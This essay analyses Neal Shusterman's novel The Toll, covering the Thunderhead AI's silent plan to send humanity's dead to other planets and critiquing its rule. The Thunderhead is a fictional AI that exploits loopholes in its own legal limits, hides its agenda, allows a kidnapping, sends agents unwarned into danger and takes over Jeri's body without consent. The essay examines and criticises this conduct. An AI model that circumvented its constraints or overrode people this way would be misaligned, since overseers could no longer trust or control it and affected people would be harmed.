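# Neal Shusterman's The Toll and the Thunderhead's long plan for humanity

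## How the Thunderhead governs, and how it acts while silent

*The Toll* is a young adult science fiction novel by the American writer Neal Shusterman, the third in his series Arc of a Scythe. Simon & Schuster published it in November 2019, after *Scythe* (2016) and *Thunderhead* (2018). The series is set on a future Earth where nobody dies of natural causes and an artificial intelligence, the Thunderhead, does nearly all the work of government. By early in the third novel, the Thunderhead has stopped speaking to everyone except one young man, Greyson Tolliver. While silent, it continues to govern and prepares to send part of humanity to other planets.

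### A world without natural death

People in the novels carry nanites, microscopic machines that dull pain, steady moods and repair the body. In the first chapter of *The Toll*, which AbeBooks' *Surrender to the Momentum* reprints, Greyson breaks his forearm on a granite step, and the bones have healed by the time he wakes hours later. People whose bodies fail completely are only "deadish," and a flying ambulance takes them to a revival center, where they wake up, though fire and acid still kill permanently. People can also reset themselves to a younger age repeatedly.

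A population that never dies keeps growing, so the founders of this new order created the scythedom, a self-governing body with a license to kill to hold the numbers down. Scythes call a killing a gleaning, and the Thunderhead may not revive anyone they glean. But it keeps the victim's memories, which nanites upload during life. Friends and relatives can visit a "memory construct", a hologram that answers questions from the stored record.

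The Thunderhead grew out of "the cloud" in about 2042. According to the fan-run Arc of a Scythe Wiki, it works through almost everything from computers and cameras to public cars, and in the second novel it says it can hold more than fifteen billion conversations at once. It repairs bridges, plans cities and pays a basic income. In *Thunderhead*, it says the Earth could sustain ten billion people at most before it took over. It also runs social experiments, keeping one charter region on each continent with its own rules. Children in Madagascar grow up without a gender and choose one as adults. In Antarctica, the Thunderhead linked people's minds so that they could all read one another's, a trial described in *The Toll* as one of the less successful.

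It could run all this without human staff, but it chose to have Nimbus agents, who wear cloud-gray suits and train for five years before dealing with the public on its behalf. Greyson wanted to be one because he felt he owed the Thunderhead something. His parents had already raised several families and had little interest left for him, so the Thunderhead was his main company and more or less raised him. He loved it, as most people did, because "it held no guile, no malice, no agenda", in the words of *Thunderhead*, though by the third book it does have an agenda and hides it.

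The Thunderhead has no authority over the scythedom. A rule called the Separation of Scythe and State forbids it to interfere in scythes' affairs or converse with them. Scythes may use it only as a database, while everyone else can ask it for advice, according to LitCharts' *Chapter 15*. The novels give two somewhat different reasons for the separation. In a passage from the first book that LitCharts quotes, people hold that taking a life requires conscience and consciousness, and nobody could prove that the Thunderhead had either. In the second book, *Thunderhead*, the AI says that if it decided who died, it would become the unblinking totalitarian that people had once feared AI would be. Its reason implies that it has a scrupulous mind, whereas the founders doubted that it had a mind at all. Either way, the Thunderhead cannot intervene, and in *Thunderhead* it says of the scythedom, "I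 must endure any abomination that it inflicts upon the world."

The other people the Thunderhead does not talk to are the unsavories, who are given that status for breaking rules. Losing the Thunderhead's conversation is the main part of the punishment. Unsavories and scythes can still search the backbrain, the raw store of everything the AI knows, but they get no help finding anything there. Because the Thunderhead assigns unsavory status itself, it can decide whom it is forbidden to speak to.

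### The first two novels

In *Scythe*, two teenagers, Citra Terranova and Rowan Damisch, become apprentices to Scythe Faraday, an honorable member of the order, and his colleagues rule that whichever of them qualifies must glean the other. Faraday fakes his own death hoping to free them, but Citra passes to Scythe Curie and Rowan to Robert Goddard, a scythe who enjoys mass killing and whom Rowan eventually beheads. Citra qualifies as Scythe Anastasia and uses her ring to give Rowan a year's immunity from gleaning. In *Thunderhead*, Rowan hunts corrupt scythes, and Goddard returns because a follower saved his head and attached it to another man's body. Greyson, by now a trainee Nimbus agent, throws himself in front of a car to save Citra and Curie from an ambush. The academy expels him for meddling in scythe business and he becomes unsavory, but the Thunderhead lets him know through an agent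 that he is really working undercover for it. Under the name Slayd Bridger he foils a second attempt on the two scythes, then hides in a monastery of the Tonists, a religious movement built around sound. Goddard meanwhile runs against Curie for High Blade, or chief scythe, of the region of MidMerica. When the scythedom's highest council, which sits on the artificial island of Endura, rules against him, he sinks the island and the council with it. Curie seals Citra and Rowan in a vault and dies. The Thunderhead had only been able to "watch unblinkingly" as humankind harmed itself, a phrase quoted in Machine Vision UiB's *arc scythe series*. Now it sets off every alarm in the world, screams through every loudspeaker and brands all of humanity unsavory except Greyson, whose own time as an unsavory ends.

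### What stops and what goes on

The Thunderhead stops talking. It sends each Nimbus agent a message saying their services are no longer required, and their organization, the Authority Interface, ceases to exist. The agents in the first chapter of *The Toll* look as if they have not changed their suits since, and one still wears a dead earpiece. The Thunderhead used to tell emergency crews what to expect before they arrived. Now, Shusterman writes, it sounds an alarm, programs their GPS and lets them "figure the rest out for themselves".

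The Thunderhead keeps acting while it is silent, so the crews still get an alarm. Kirkus Reviews writes that the AI "still runs the world but speaks only to Greyson Tolliver". Nanites still heal, ambulances still fly, and cameras still record. The Thunderhead can also open every lock in a building when it wants to. It still listens to everyone. When visitors ask Greyson whether he can still speak to it, he points out that anybody can, but only he gets an answer.

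People feel the loss most where they most need advice, because the scythes are now slipping out of control. *Das Vermächtnis der Ältesten* (Shusterman, 2019), the German edition of the novel, opens with Goddard's inaugural speech as High Blade. Goddard blames Rowan for Endura, says no higher authority is left, and suspends the gleaning quota. Scythes in his region may kill as few people as they see fit, while others kill more to make up the difference.

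SuperSummary's *The Toll*, a study guide to the book, calls the silence a ruse that covers a secret plan. That seems about half right. The Thunderhead screams at Endura out of grief, and the branding follows at once, before it has ordered any machine parts. But the silence soon becomes useful. Citra discovers that scythes destroyed earlier colonies on the Moon, on Mars and in orbit, because people who could move to other worlds would have no need of scythes. Any new attempt to leave the Earth has to stay hidden from them. The Thunderhead is known for having no guile, and would find it hard to keep that secret while chatting with billions of people a day, so silence keeps it from letting anything slip.

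But the branding also limits the Thunderhead, which from this point works under three restrictions. It may not answer an unsavory, which now means anyone but Greyson, and it may not interfere with scythes. It also cannot notice or remember one patch of the Pacific, because the founders of the scythedom planted a program in it that, for most of its existence, it did not know about. According to the Arc of a Scythe Wiki, Shusterman has said that the Thunderhead does not change its rules but works through their loopholes and gray areas. It had already done this in the first novel, when it gave Citra, then an apprentice scythe, a vital clue to Faraday's disappearance while she was deadish and the ban on interfering with scythes apparently did not cover her.

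### The blind spot

Early in *The Toll*, three former Nimbus agents kidnap Greyson from the monastery at night, tie him to a chair and put a sack over his head. Their leader, Audra Hilliard, used to direct the Authority Interface in Fulcrum City, MidMerica's capital. They have searched the backbrain for the name of anyone who is not unsavory and found only Greyson's. They beg him to ask the Thunderhead what they should do with themselves. Greyson borrows an earpiece that is dead for them but works for him, and relays the reply: two numbers, "8.167, 167.733", and a wish that they have a pleasant afternoon.

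The law forbids the Thunderhead to speak to the agents, but the Thunderhead can speak to Greyson, who is free to repeat what he hears. It refuses to explain the numbers even to him, so he has nothing more to tell the agents.

Hilliard reads them as a latitude and longitude. They lead to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, the center of the blind spot that the founders hid from the Thunderhead. The Thunderhead learned of the blind spot in the second novel by watching Faraday and a librarian, Munira Atrushi, work out from old records in the Library of Alexandria that a piece of the map was missing. According to the wiki, this gave it its first experience of betrayal. It still cannot see inside the blind spot unless people go there.

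The Thunderhead knows about Greyson's kidnapping beforehand and lets it happen. Afterward it tells him that the event had to be authentic to look authentic to the kidnappers, and that he was never in real danger. It does not say why the kidnappers needed so convincing a kidnapping. Greyson, who has spent hours bound and half suffocated, concludes that despite its empathy, the Thunderhead cannot understand that being terrified of the unknown is just as bad when there turns out to be nothing to fear.

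Hilliard recruits a fleet of her former colleagues, other Nimbus agents, and sails for the coordinates. As they approach the atoll, an automatic defense system opens fire with lasers. Faraday and Munira are already on the island, stranded since the same system shot down their plane. They wreck the gun by stuffing coconuts into its barrel, but too late to save most of the ships. Arc of Scythe Wiki's *Nimbus agents* gives the toll as 834 dead and 143 survivors, so about six in seven died, in a world where accidents are not supposed to kill anyone. Hilliard blames herself and takes her own life soon after landing. The Thunderhead could not see the guns and may not have known they were there. But it knew that it was sending people somewhere it could not watch over them, and it gave them the coordinates without a warning.

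The survivors now have to report back, but an electromagnetic shield around the atoll drowns out every transmission with static. Loriana Barchok, a young agent with little standing among her colleagues, uses the static itself as a signal. As SuperSummary recounts, she punctuates it with pulses in a code similar to Morse. The Thunderhead is banned from answering unsavories, but it can still hear them. The founders' program hides the atoll, but the Thunderhead can still detect a pattern of noise from somewhere it cannot see. It does not reply in words, but the next day a plane flies over the atoll, where planes never fly, and Loriana understands that her message has arrived. From then on, the Thunderhead can act on the existence of a place that its programming was meant to hide from it.

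The Thunderhead next orders machine and electronic parts from three manufacturers in different parts of the world, none of which knows about the other two. Everyone who works there is unsavory, so the Thunderhead may not talk to them, but evidently it can still send them purchase orders. Because the job is divided, no single factory can tell what the parts are for, and neither can a scythe who looks into one of them. The manufacturers can see that the job is odd, but they are mainly delighted to have heard from the Thunderhead at all.

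Supplies follow on self-steering ships. One delivery includes artichokes, Faraday's favorite vegetable. Faraday, who has withdrawn to an outlying islet in grief over Curie, knows that only the Thunderhead could have remembered this. Because he is a scythe, the gift is about as close as it can come to greeting him. The Thunderhead still hasn't spoken to Loriana either, but another ship brings her a package that opens only to her fingerprints and blood. It contains blueprints for what the Thunderhead means to build on the atoll, and they fill her with joy and dread.

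### Greyson becomes the Toll

The kidnapping has ended Greyson's obscurity. Back at the monastery, Curate Mendoza, who runs the place, sees that word of him will spread and decides that they must bring him "to market". Mendoza worked in advertising before he found religion and, according to the Arc of a Scythe Wiki, came up with genetically engineered blue polar bears to sell a soft drink. He shortens Greyson's surname, Tolliver, to "the Toll", dresses him in purple robs, has people address him as "Your Sonority" and seats him under the ruined Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge in New York to receive petitioners. He also teaches Tonists, who had always shunned the Thunderhead, to revere a trinity of the Tone, the Toll and the Thunder.

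Petitioners cannot check whether the answers they get come from the Thunderhead. Ezra Van Otterloo, a painter of harmless public murals, asks how he might become a great artist, and Greyson tells him that the Thunderhead wants him to paint "unsavory art", work that breaks the rules. Greyson invented this answer. The Thunderhead scolds him afterward, and he replies that it had asked him to contribute, not just be a mouthpiece. Ezra leaves happy and the advice helps him, but he has based his career on something Greyson made up on the spot. Someone else who controlled access to Greyson could do the same with worse intentions.

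Goddard notices the new prophet, Greyson, and sends Scythe Jim Morrison, who gleans with his bare hands, to kill him. Morrison gets himself hired as a pastry chef at the abbey where Greyson now lives. The Thunderhead can't tell Greyson who the chef is, because that would interfere in a gleaning and clearly breach the separation of scythe and state. Instead, it goes quiet whenever Morrison appears. The rule already requires it to be silent toward scythes, but Greyson is used to hearing its voice in his ear and can work out what the silence means. According to SuperSummary, when Morrison comes close one night in the kitchen, Greyson stabs him in the eye with a cake fork and runs.

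The Thunderhead's next act is harder to square with the rule. As Morrison closes in, it gives Greyson the words of a song by the original Jim Morrison, the rock singer whose name the scythe had taken, and it picks the scythe's favorite. Morrison hears the words, realizes that Greyson really does have a line to the Thunderhead, and freezes long enough for the guards to seize him. The Thunderhead has stopped a gleaning, and its best defense under the letter of the law is that Greyson did the talking and the words were not its own. Four Tonists are dead by then. Greyson spares Morrison in return for his service as a bodyguard, and they announce that the Toll was among the victims.

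For the next two years Greyson travels in secret, trying to calm the Sibilants, violent Tonist sects that have made a martyr of him. The Thunderhead helps him appear to work miracles. Because it can steer animals through their nanites, it makes a flock of birds descend on one group at his signal. It also tells him things about the members of another group that only it could know. Meanwhile, Mendoza spreads false reports that the Toll has been seen. According to *The Toll*, these rumors hold the faithful together and protect Greyson, because scythes who have chased a few of them stop believing any.

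The most elaborate workaround comes after a salvage crew has raised Citra and Rowan from the wreck of Endura and doctors have revived them. Citra is making broadcasts about the scythedom's crimes and needs a witness, Scythe Dante Alighieri, who is in hiding. The Thunderhead knows where he is but says it cannot tell her, because that would mean helping one scythe against others. Greyson remembers the trialogue, a ritual that lets a Nimbus agent communicate with a scythe without breaking the law. In its official form, as the Arc of a Scythe Wiki describes it, the parties sit in the three compartments of an old cathedral confessional. The scythe speaks to a go-between, who repeats the words to a Nimbus agent, who answers only if an answer would not violate the separation, which it often would. In the second novel, Xenocrates, then High Blade of MidMerica, used a trialogue to ask for help in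 catching Rowan. The reply was that Rowan had finished his apprenticeship and had a ring, so the Thunderhead considered him a scythe, and catching him was a matter for the scythedom.

Greyson's version is looser. He takes the agent's part himself and uses Jerico (Jeri) Soberanis, the salvage captain who found Citra, as go-between. The Thunderhead makes conversation about Jeri's background, wonders whether Jeri might like to live in a region's most inland city, and lists places where jacaranda trees grow. None of this is about a scythe, but Greyson listens for remarks that seem out of place. According to SuperSummary, he puts the two together and arrives at the most inland city of Britannia. They find Alighieri in Warwickshire. He is vain enough to talk, and tells the world that scythes crashed a shuttle into the orbital colony NewHope to kill everyone aboard, and that Goddard planned it.

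Goddard responds with open war on the Tonists. Greyson forbids them to strike back and passes on a strange instruction from the Thunderhead to stop cremating their dead. Mendoza, who invented the Toll, wants retaliation. The two quarrel, Greyson strips him of his office, and Mendoza sets out to prove Greyson a false prophet. Mendoza later admits to Goddard that he was behind a Sibilant attack on the palace of Tenkamenin, the High Blade of SubSahara, who was sheltering Citra and died in the attack.

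## The plan: ships, stored minds and a successor AI

Greyson's order to stop cremating the dead is part of a plan that the Thunderhead has been pursuing secretly during its silence. The plan starts from the problem of population growth, which the scythes were supposed to prevent but fall far short of preventing. According to Bookishelf's review, *The Toll by Neal Shusterman*, they kill only about five million people a year and the population still climbs. The Thunderhead can hold fifteen billion conversations at once. If that is also the number of people, the scythes kill one person in three thousand each year, or about 0.03%. Almost nobody dies of anything else, so very few births are enough to offset those deaths.

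### The lost colonies

According to SuperSummary, the Thunderhead tried to relieve the Earth by founding colonies on the Moon, on Mars and in orbit, but all three ended in what the public took for technical failures. Tenkamenin, the High Blade who shelters Citra, has come across information about the colonies and wants her to find it for herself. He gives her an origami swan with the dates of the three disasters written inside, and she starts searching the backbrain.

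Officially, the atmosphere failed at Nectaris Prime, the Moon colony. Citra finds that the Thunderhead had put the chance of such a failure that day at almost zero. She also finds its statement, "Lunar event beyond Thunderhead jurisdiction". Since the scythedom is the best-known thing beyond its jurisdiction, the statement suggests that scythes were involved without saying so. The Mars records list a survivor named Carson Lusk, who then vanishes from the archive. Old footage shows Lusk as the young valet assigned to Xenocrates, who had arrived shortly before the disaster. Lusk is Goddard, who lived in the Mars colony before he became a scythe and hated it there.

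The evidence for the Moon and Mars is circumstantial, but Citra has Alighieri's confession for the orbital colony, NewHope, and he confirms that the motive was to keep scythes necessary. TV Tropes notes a smaller clue in the first novel, where the first person Goddard kills is a salesman of hibernation technology. The Thunderhead later counts this death as further proof that Goddard has been sabotaging space travel.

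### Forty-two ships

The blueprints that filled Loriana with joy and dread are for 42 spaceships, labeled "cradles of civilization". By the time Citra's broadcasts reach Kwajalein, the former Nimbus agents have built the ships, along with roads, launchpads and a convention center. A fiber-optic cable now runs from the atoll to the edge of the blind spot, finally giving the Thunderhead a connection there. Bob Sykora, one of Greyson's kidnappers, believes he is in charge of the agents and expects the ships to fail because every earlier venture off the Earth did. He is relying on the same false history that Citra is exposing.

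Early on, the Thunderhead tells Greyson that humanity "must be pushed out of the nest" to grow. The Thunderhead's mood darkens after Goddard invites a crowd to a stadium in Mile High City to watch Rowan burn. Rowan's rescuers get him out, and Goddard has the 30,000 spectators gleaned instead. The Thunderhead calls the massacre a "grim fulcrum" that will change many things.

Faraday learns of the plan from Citra and works out what it might have been in better times. Scythes would have kept gleaning, and the Thunderhead would have sent the dead to colonies where they could live again. He thinks it is too late for that, and that the ships are now an escape, because the Thunderhead has lost hope for the people on Earth.

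The version he imagines would also have needed far more ships. Each of the 42 carries about a thousand bodies, 42,000 in all, and at five million gleanings a year the scythes kill that many people in three days. Moving everyone they glean would take about 119 such fleets a year. Each ship also has room for 30 living people, or 1,260 across the fleet. That is too few to relieve an Earth with billions of people, but the fleet can put people in places that scythes can't reach.

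The bodies come from Goddard's war on the Tonists. The scythes' commandments forbid bias in choosing whom to glean, so he first has the definition of bias narrowed to cover only groups registered with his scythedom, then rejects the Tonists' application. According to Arc of a Scythe Wiki, the Thunderhead warned Greyson that a mass gleaning was coming and that the dead must be packed and shipped. At a monastery in Tallahassee, scythes kill more than 150 people. The survivors are gathering the corpses for cremation when refrigerated trucks arrive to collect the bodies.

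Greyson, Citra and Jeri travel to the atoll with the crates on a container ship. When Greyson tells Loriana that he has brought her 42,000 colonists, it takes her a moment to understand that he means the dead.

Cirrus, the successor AI, has made no agreement with the founders, so, unlike the Thunderhead, it can revive the gleaned. It will travel with the bodies and wake them when they arrive.

### Whose minds?

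SuperSummary reports that Cirrus plans to implant the dead Tonists' bodies with other people's minds from the Thunderhead's store, because it considers Tonists poor at adapting. Sister Astrid, a Tonist in Greyson's circle, begs it to let the dead on at least one ship keep their own identities so that her religion has a chance of surviving. Cirrus agrees and gives her the ship with the longest journey, but the Tonist bodies on the other ships will still receive other people's minds.

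The minds come from memory constructs, whose limits are clearest in the case of Tyger Salazar, Rowan's best friend. Scythe Ayn Rand, the follower who brought Goddard back, gleaned Tyger to get a body for Goddard's head. In *The Toll* she regrets it and visits his construct. The Thunderhead has the sanctums where people visit constructs built in hard-to-reach places, in this case across a glacier, so that mourners won't spend their lives there. Tyger's construct is friendly but doesn't know her, because his nanites last uploaded his memories just before they met. Everything that happened between them, including his death, is missing. The construct doesn't retain anything new, so on every visit she introduces herself again, asks the same questions and gets the same answers.

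At the end of the novel, Ayn apparently puts Tyger's memories into the living body that is mostly his but has Goddard's head. He wakes with a stranger's face and still doesn't know her. She tells him that he is "still seven-eighths yourself", and more than that now that he has his construct back. In a living brain he can form new memories, which the hologram never could. Cirrus plans to do much the same with tens of thousands of colonists, except that their bodies will be entirely someone else's. In *Gleanings*, Shusterman's 2022 story collection, Scythe Curie wakes as one of these colonists. Arc of Scythe Wiki's *Cirrus Alpha* identifies the body as Jessica Wildblood's and the place as a moon of the planet K2-18b.

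Shusterman wrote about this kind of survival before the novel came out, and he was much less sure of it. In *‘Thunderhead’ author Neal Shusterman discusses the future of artificial intelligence* (Shusterman, 2018), an essay published with the second book, he imagines people giving up their bodies to live inside computers. He wrote that his deepest fear was that our digital selves "might not be alive, just mimicking life", in which case we would be killing ourselves by moving into computers.

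The colonists avoid the worst of this, since nobody gives up a living body to be stored and the stored minds are eventually put into living bodies. Ayn's behavior suggests that this difference matters, because she can talk to Tyger's construct but clearly doesn't think she has Tyger. But his doubt still applies when a record is put into a body. If nanites save only a record of a person, the woman who wakes up on the moon of K2-18b may be somebody new who remembers being Curie. The story treats her as Curie and lets her start an ordinary life.

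### Ten million drafts

The Thunderhead needs more than ten million attempts to create Cirrus, its successor. Between the chapters, Shusterman prints numbered dialogues between two unnamed speakers, who turn out to be the Thunderhead and trial versions of Cirrus. The Thunderhead questions each version and deletes those that fall short. In iteration 53, the first that readers see, it asks what the new version has learned about humankind. The reply, quoted in part on Goodreads' *The Toll Quotes*, is that it "can't see why I should concern myself with humankind at all". The Thunderhead, which needs a successor it can leave in charge of a ship full of people, ends the iteration.

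Later versions are harder to delete. Iteration 9,000,349 knows what happened to its predecessors and says it is afraid. The Thunderhead answers that "it is the nature of life to fear its own end", takes the fear as proof that they are both alive, and promises the iteration that it will live on in the successor. It then continues the deletions. Before the war on the Tonists begins, the Thunderhead speaks to Greyson in his sleep and confesses that it is terrified of making a mistake with the plan, although it is supposed to be free of both error and fear.

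Iteration 10,241,177, the last to be discarded, identifies the problem. Biological beings made the Thunderhead, and anything it makes will be incomplete without "an intimate connection" to those origins. The Thunderhead has watched people for two centuries without ever having a body.

Just before dawn, on the deck of the container ship, the Thunderhead gets a human body by taking over Jeri's without asking. Greyson knows at once who is speaking to him. The Thunderhead tells him that being in a human body is exquisite because everything feels so sharp. It never wants to leave, but says it will, to prove itself stronger than the temptation. It asks to touch Greyson's cheek, does so with Jeri's fingers, and leaves. According to the chapter's title, all this takes fifty-three seconds. Jeri collapses into Greyson's arms, and he says that Jeri has been sleepwalking.

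According to the Arc of a Scythe Wiki, Cirrus comes out of that moment. The first trial version had no interest in people, and the frightened one had feelings but no more experience of a body than the Thunderhead did. Cirrus begins with a memory of sensation, of affection for one person, and of wanting something and letting it go. This partly corrects the fault Greyson noticed after his kidnapping. But a minute at sunrise with somebody it loves is a very selective sample of human life and teaches it little about terror. Shusterman presents the change as a kind of birth and doesn't explain the engineering.

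Cirrus shows little grief for the deleted versions. It compares them to the billions of prospective lives that perish in every species so that one can thrive, and says they were needed, "each and every one, in order to get to me".

It can also talk to anybody, and it speaks to Rowan first. The Texan scythes who saved him from the fire have pressed him into killing Goddard's allies. He is waiting for one of them at a café in the Region of the Rising Sun when a voice tells him to fetch a thermal jacket from a nearby robot. He follows its instructions to hide in one of the refrigerated crates, and workers at the atoll find him nearly frozen among the dead. He and Citra meet there for the first time since their rescue from the wreck of Endura. They agree to give up being scythes and leave on one of the ships.

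Each ship gets its own copy of Cirrus, with four conditions under which it must destroy itself and everything aboard:

- no living human remains on the ship
- the destination shows clear signs of intelligent life
- the society on board has become irreversibly toxic
- the ship is too badly damaged to arrive

The wiki also reports that, in a September 2025 question-and-answer session, Shusterman said the copies can't communicate with one another until all the colonies have reached their planets. He wanted each Cirrus to serve only its own people.

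### The launch

Goddard finds the atoll through a tracking beacon on the container ship's hull. Citra gave the harbormaster at Guam immunity from gleaning in return for letting the ship through, and he hid the beacon there. Goddard flies in with four other planes, bringing Ayn and Mendoza. In exchange for protection for his own faction of Tonists, Mendoza has offered to arrange more attacks on scythes so that frightened regions will turn to Goddard.

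The Thunderhead detects the planes and moves up the launch, which it had set for dawn. The crews run for the ships. When the other four planes turn back, Goddard attacks alone and destroys two ships with missiles as they take off. Debris hits Citra, and Rowan carries her, bleeding, onto their ship. Goddard steers toward its open hatch. Ayn, who needs Goddard's body for Tyger, then renders him deadish, pulls him into a safety pod with her, and pushes Mendoza out to his death.

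Cirrus puts Citra in the hold, where she freezes along with the Tonist dead, and promises to revive her with her memories intact. Rowan wants to be frozen beside her, but Cirrus insists that he stay awake and lead the crew. The journey takes 117 years, and he can reset his age along the way. When Citra wakes, she thinks they were running across the atoll only moments ago.

Some accounts of the ending give a much longer journey because they describe a different ship. Bookishelf's "sixteen centuries" refers to Astrid's 1,683-year voyage to Kepler-186f. According to the wiki, Citra and Rowan are going to TRAPPIST-1e, a real planet in a system about 39 light-years from Earth (Stolte, 2025, *A new look at TRAPPIST-1e, an Earth-sized, habitable-zone exoplanet*). To get there in 117 years, their ship must travel at a third of the speed of light. At that speed, Astrid's ship would cover 561 light-years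 in 1,683 years, which is roughly the distance to Kepler-186f.

In the panic, nobody else boards Astrid's ship. Cirrus had put the ship's chance of success at 44% when it expected a full crew. Now, if Astrid dies on the way, Cirrus has to destroy the ship and the thousand Tonists she persuaded it to spare. She accepts this as the will of the Tone. Passages of future scripture in the novel indicate that she survives and becomes the mother of her people.

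### The odds for the fleet

Sending many ships makes it more likely that at least one will found a colony. If each of 42 ships independently has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^42. Using Astrid's figure of 44% for every ship, the chance that all of them fail is 0.56^42, or less than one in thirty billion. Even at an illustrative 5% per ship, the chance of at least one success is about 88%. Losing two ships to Goddard lowers that to 87%.

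The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the ships fail independently. All the ships come from one set of blueprints and carry identical copies of one AI, so a flaw in either could doom every colony. If there were a one-in-ten chance of such a flaw, no number of ships could raise the odds of success above 90%. Goddard's attack also threatened every ship at once, because the whole fleet was in one place. Once the ships are far apart, their risks are more independent. The wiki lists three ships that are lost on the way, to human error with the life support, an interstellar rock and social collapse. It lists four that arrive, including Astrid's.

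### The fail-safe

This plan does not help the people who stay behind. They depend on the founders' fail-safe, which Faraday has been unable to reach because its steel door needs two scythe rings. He gets in with Citra's ring and his own, and finds a transmitter and the journal of the founder Da Vinci. The twelve founders had disagreed about how to limit the population. Eight, including Da Vinci, wanted scythes, and four wanted to bring back disease. Da Vinci came to suspect that two of the four, Sappho and Confucius, had been murdered and had not gleaned themselves. Munira reads on and learns that the founders, whom Faraday had revered, all killed one another.

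After the last ship has gone, he and Munira pull the switch. A pulse of gamma radiation shatters every scythe diamond in the world. There are about 12,000 in scythes' rings, and the vault on Endura held another 400,000. (SuperSummary's plot overview gives 40,000 for the vault, but its chapter summary gives 400,000.) Some of the diamonds contain nanite-borne plagues (ten, according to TV Tropes), which will return every 20 years and kill 5% of humanity each time. This fail-safe is what the four founders who lost the argument had proposed.

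Losing 5% of the population to plague every 20 years is equivalent to losing about 0.26% a year. Gleaning killed about 0.03% a year if the population was fifteen billion, or 0.05% if it was ten billion. The plagues therefore kill five to eight times as many people as the scythes did, at least before Goddard lifted the quotas. In a population of fifteen billion, each outbreak would kill 750 million. Even so, the population would stop growing only if there were no more than about 2.6 births a year per thousand people, which is extremely low by historical standards.

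With the plagues, people like Goddard no longer choose who dies. A few scythes remain to help the dying, and Faraday becomes one of them. He goes only to homes where someone has sent for him.

### Greyson's last conversation

Greyson and Jeri stay on the atoll. Since the morning on the ship, Greyson has found it awkward to talk to the Thunderhead, which no longer seems artificial to him. He tells it that there are consequences for using Jeri. It protests that it broke none of its laws, and he replies, "No, but you broke mine." He declares it unsavory to him, which means he can no longer speak to it, and throws away his earpiece, though it breaks his heart. The Thunderhead, which controls the weather, makes it rain almost everywhere on Earth.

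## Is the Thunderhead's rule good? The book's argument and the objections

Greyson ends up shunning the Thunderhead, a harsher verdict than Shusterman gave in interviews around the first two books. Griffiths's *You Need To Read Neal Shusterman's 'Scythe' Now* (2016) quotes him calling the Thunderhead "the perfect ruler. Period." He was tired of stories in which AI tries to destroy people. In BookPage's *Moral questions in Shusterman's utopia* (2016), he says he wanted to take "the less travelled path" and write about an AI that turns out to be the best thing people have ever made.

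In his 2018 essay, Shusterman suggests why so few writers had done this. He cites *The Matrix*, *2001*, the *Terminator* films and *Transcendence*, in which people destroy a benevolent AI because they fear what it might become. He thinks people fear anything greater than themselves, especially something they built, because they know their own flaws and expect to find them in it. He meant the Thunderhead to have all of humanity's knowledge and wisdom without the ego.

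Shusterman told Publishers Weekly, in an interview about the second book, that he had resisted the temptation to make the Thunderhead imperfect or evil. The threat in the series comes from the scythes, because power can corrupt them. He also called the Thunderhead "a god-in-training" that slowly learns that people must be free to fail, sometimes painfully, in order to grow.

Shusterman never lays this out as an argument, but his statements add up to one:

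1. The Thunderhead makes no mistakes.
2. It has no ego and wants nothing for itself.
3. So it governs better than people do, since power corrupts them.
4. But people whom it always protects do not grow.
5. So it must step back and let them fail.

*The Toll*, which he finished after making these remarks, causes trouble for nearly every step.

### A ruler that cannot be wrong

Shusterman told Publishers Weekly that the Thunderhead can't have regrets because "everything it does is the perfect action", by definition. He could mean that the Thunderhead reliably finds the best thing to do, which a bad enough result would count against. Or he could mean that whatever the Thunderhead does counts as best, however bad the result. His working method was closer to the second reading. He told Griffiths that whenever he came across an unsolved problem in his invented world, he asked what the Thunderhead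 could do about it, then assumed that it had already done so or soon would.

The deaths at Kwajalein are the obvious test of the Thunderhead's infallibility. It couldn't see the guns that destroyed most of Hilliard's fleet, so it may have made the right choice given what it knew. But in that case infallibility only means judging risks well, and here the Thunderhead risked other people's lives on a place that somebody had gone to great lengths to hide from it.

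The Thunderhead also confesses to Greyson one night that it is terrified of getting the plan wrong. This undermines the first step of the argument, that the Thunderhead cannot make mistakes, because the fear is either reasonable or itself a mistake. A reader could rescue that step by limiting it to ordinary government, where the Thunderhead has two centuries of practice and cameras almost everywhere, and treating other planets as something new. That reading seems to fit the third book best, since the Thunderhead needs more than ten million drafts to produce a successor and so is working by trial and error, as people do.

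The word "slowly" in Shusterman's account raises another problem. If the Thunderhead only gradually realizes that protection stunts people, it seems to have stunted them for a long time. Shusterman could answer that people just coming out of war, hunger and disease needed more protection than their descendants did, so both policies were right in their time. Nothing in the novel rules this out, but only the Thunderhead judges when people need less protection.

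### What the Thunderhead wants

Shusterman himself raised a doubt about the second step in the 2018 essay, where he asks whether choices that make the Thunderhead more powerful serve humanity or the Thunderhead. He doesn't answer, and says only that people find it hard to imagine pure selflessness together with unlimited power, except in God.

By the third book the Thunderhead wants some things for itself. It is lonely, and SuperSummary compares its making of Cirrus to myths in which a solitary spirit wants to see itself multiplied. It also enjoys having a body. It had a serious reason for taking Jeri's, which was to complete its successor, but that doesn't explain why it didn't ask. The Thunderhead isn't allowed to speak to Jeri, but it could have asked through Greyson, who was on the same ship and passes its words on to people throughout the book. It seems to have touched Greyson's cheek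 mainly because it wanted to. SuperSummary calls the decision to use Jeri "at once important and unethical", which is close to Greyson's view. The Thunderhead grieves over losing Greyson but still believes it chose correctly, so Shusterman has kept his rule that it has no regrets.

The deleted iterations are a bigger problem, at least if the Thunderhead is right that they were alive. It tells one of them that fear of ending is proof of life. By that standard, it has ended more than ten million living minds, about as many as the people the scythes glean in two years. Cirrus calls these losses necessary, and the scythes defend gleaning in much the same way. The Thunderhead had refused to decide which humans die because it didn't want to become a tyrant, but it decides which iterations die, after a short interview with each. Readers who doubt that the iterations are alive can dismiss this problem,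 but the Thunderhead can't, because it has said that they are.

### Compared with whom?

The argument's third step, that the Thunderhead governs better than people, rests on a comparison with the scythedom, the one institution people kept for themselves. The scythedom produces Goddard, and its founders turn out to have killed one another, while the Thunderhead feeds, houses and heals everyone. But the comparison is lopsided, because scythes have a license to kill and no authority above them, and the trilogy has no elected human government to compare with the Thunderhead. The trilogy therefore supports only the uncontroversial claim that an incorruptible AI would do better than an unaccountable order of killers.

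Justin Barisich of BookPage also asks why this society doesn't limit births. Shusterman replies that a world with a forced quota wouldn't be perfect, because people should be free to have as many children as they like, so long as they don't impinge on others' freedom. But gleaning takes away all of a person's freedom, and so do the plagues that replace it. The founders created both, so the Thunderhead isn't responsible for either. Still, Shusterman's reply shows that he had to choose which freedoms a perfect world would protect.

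### Patronizing love and pretend jobs

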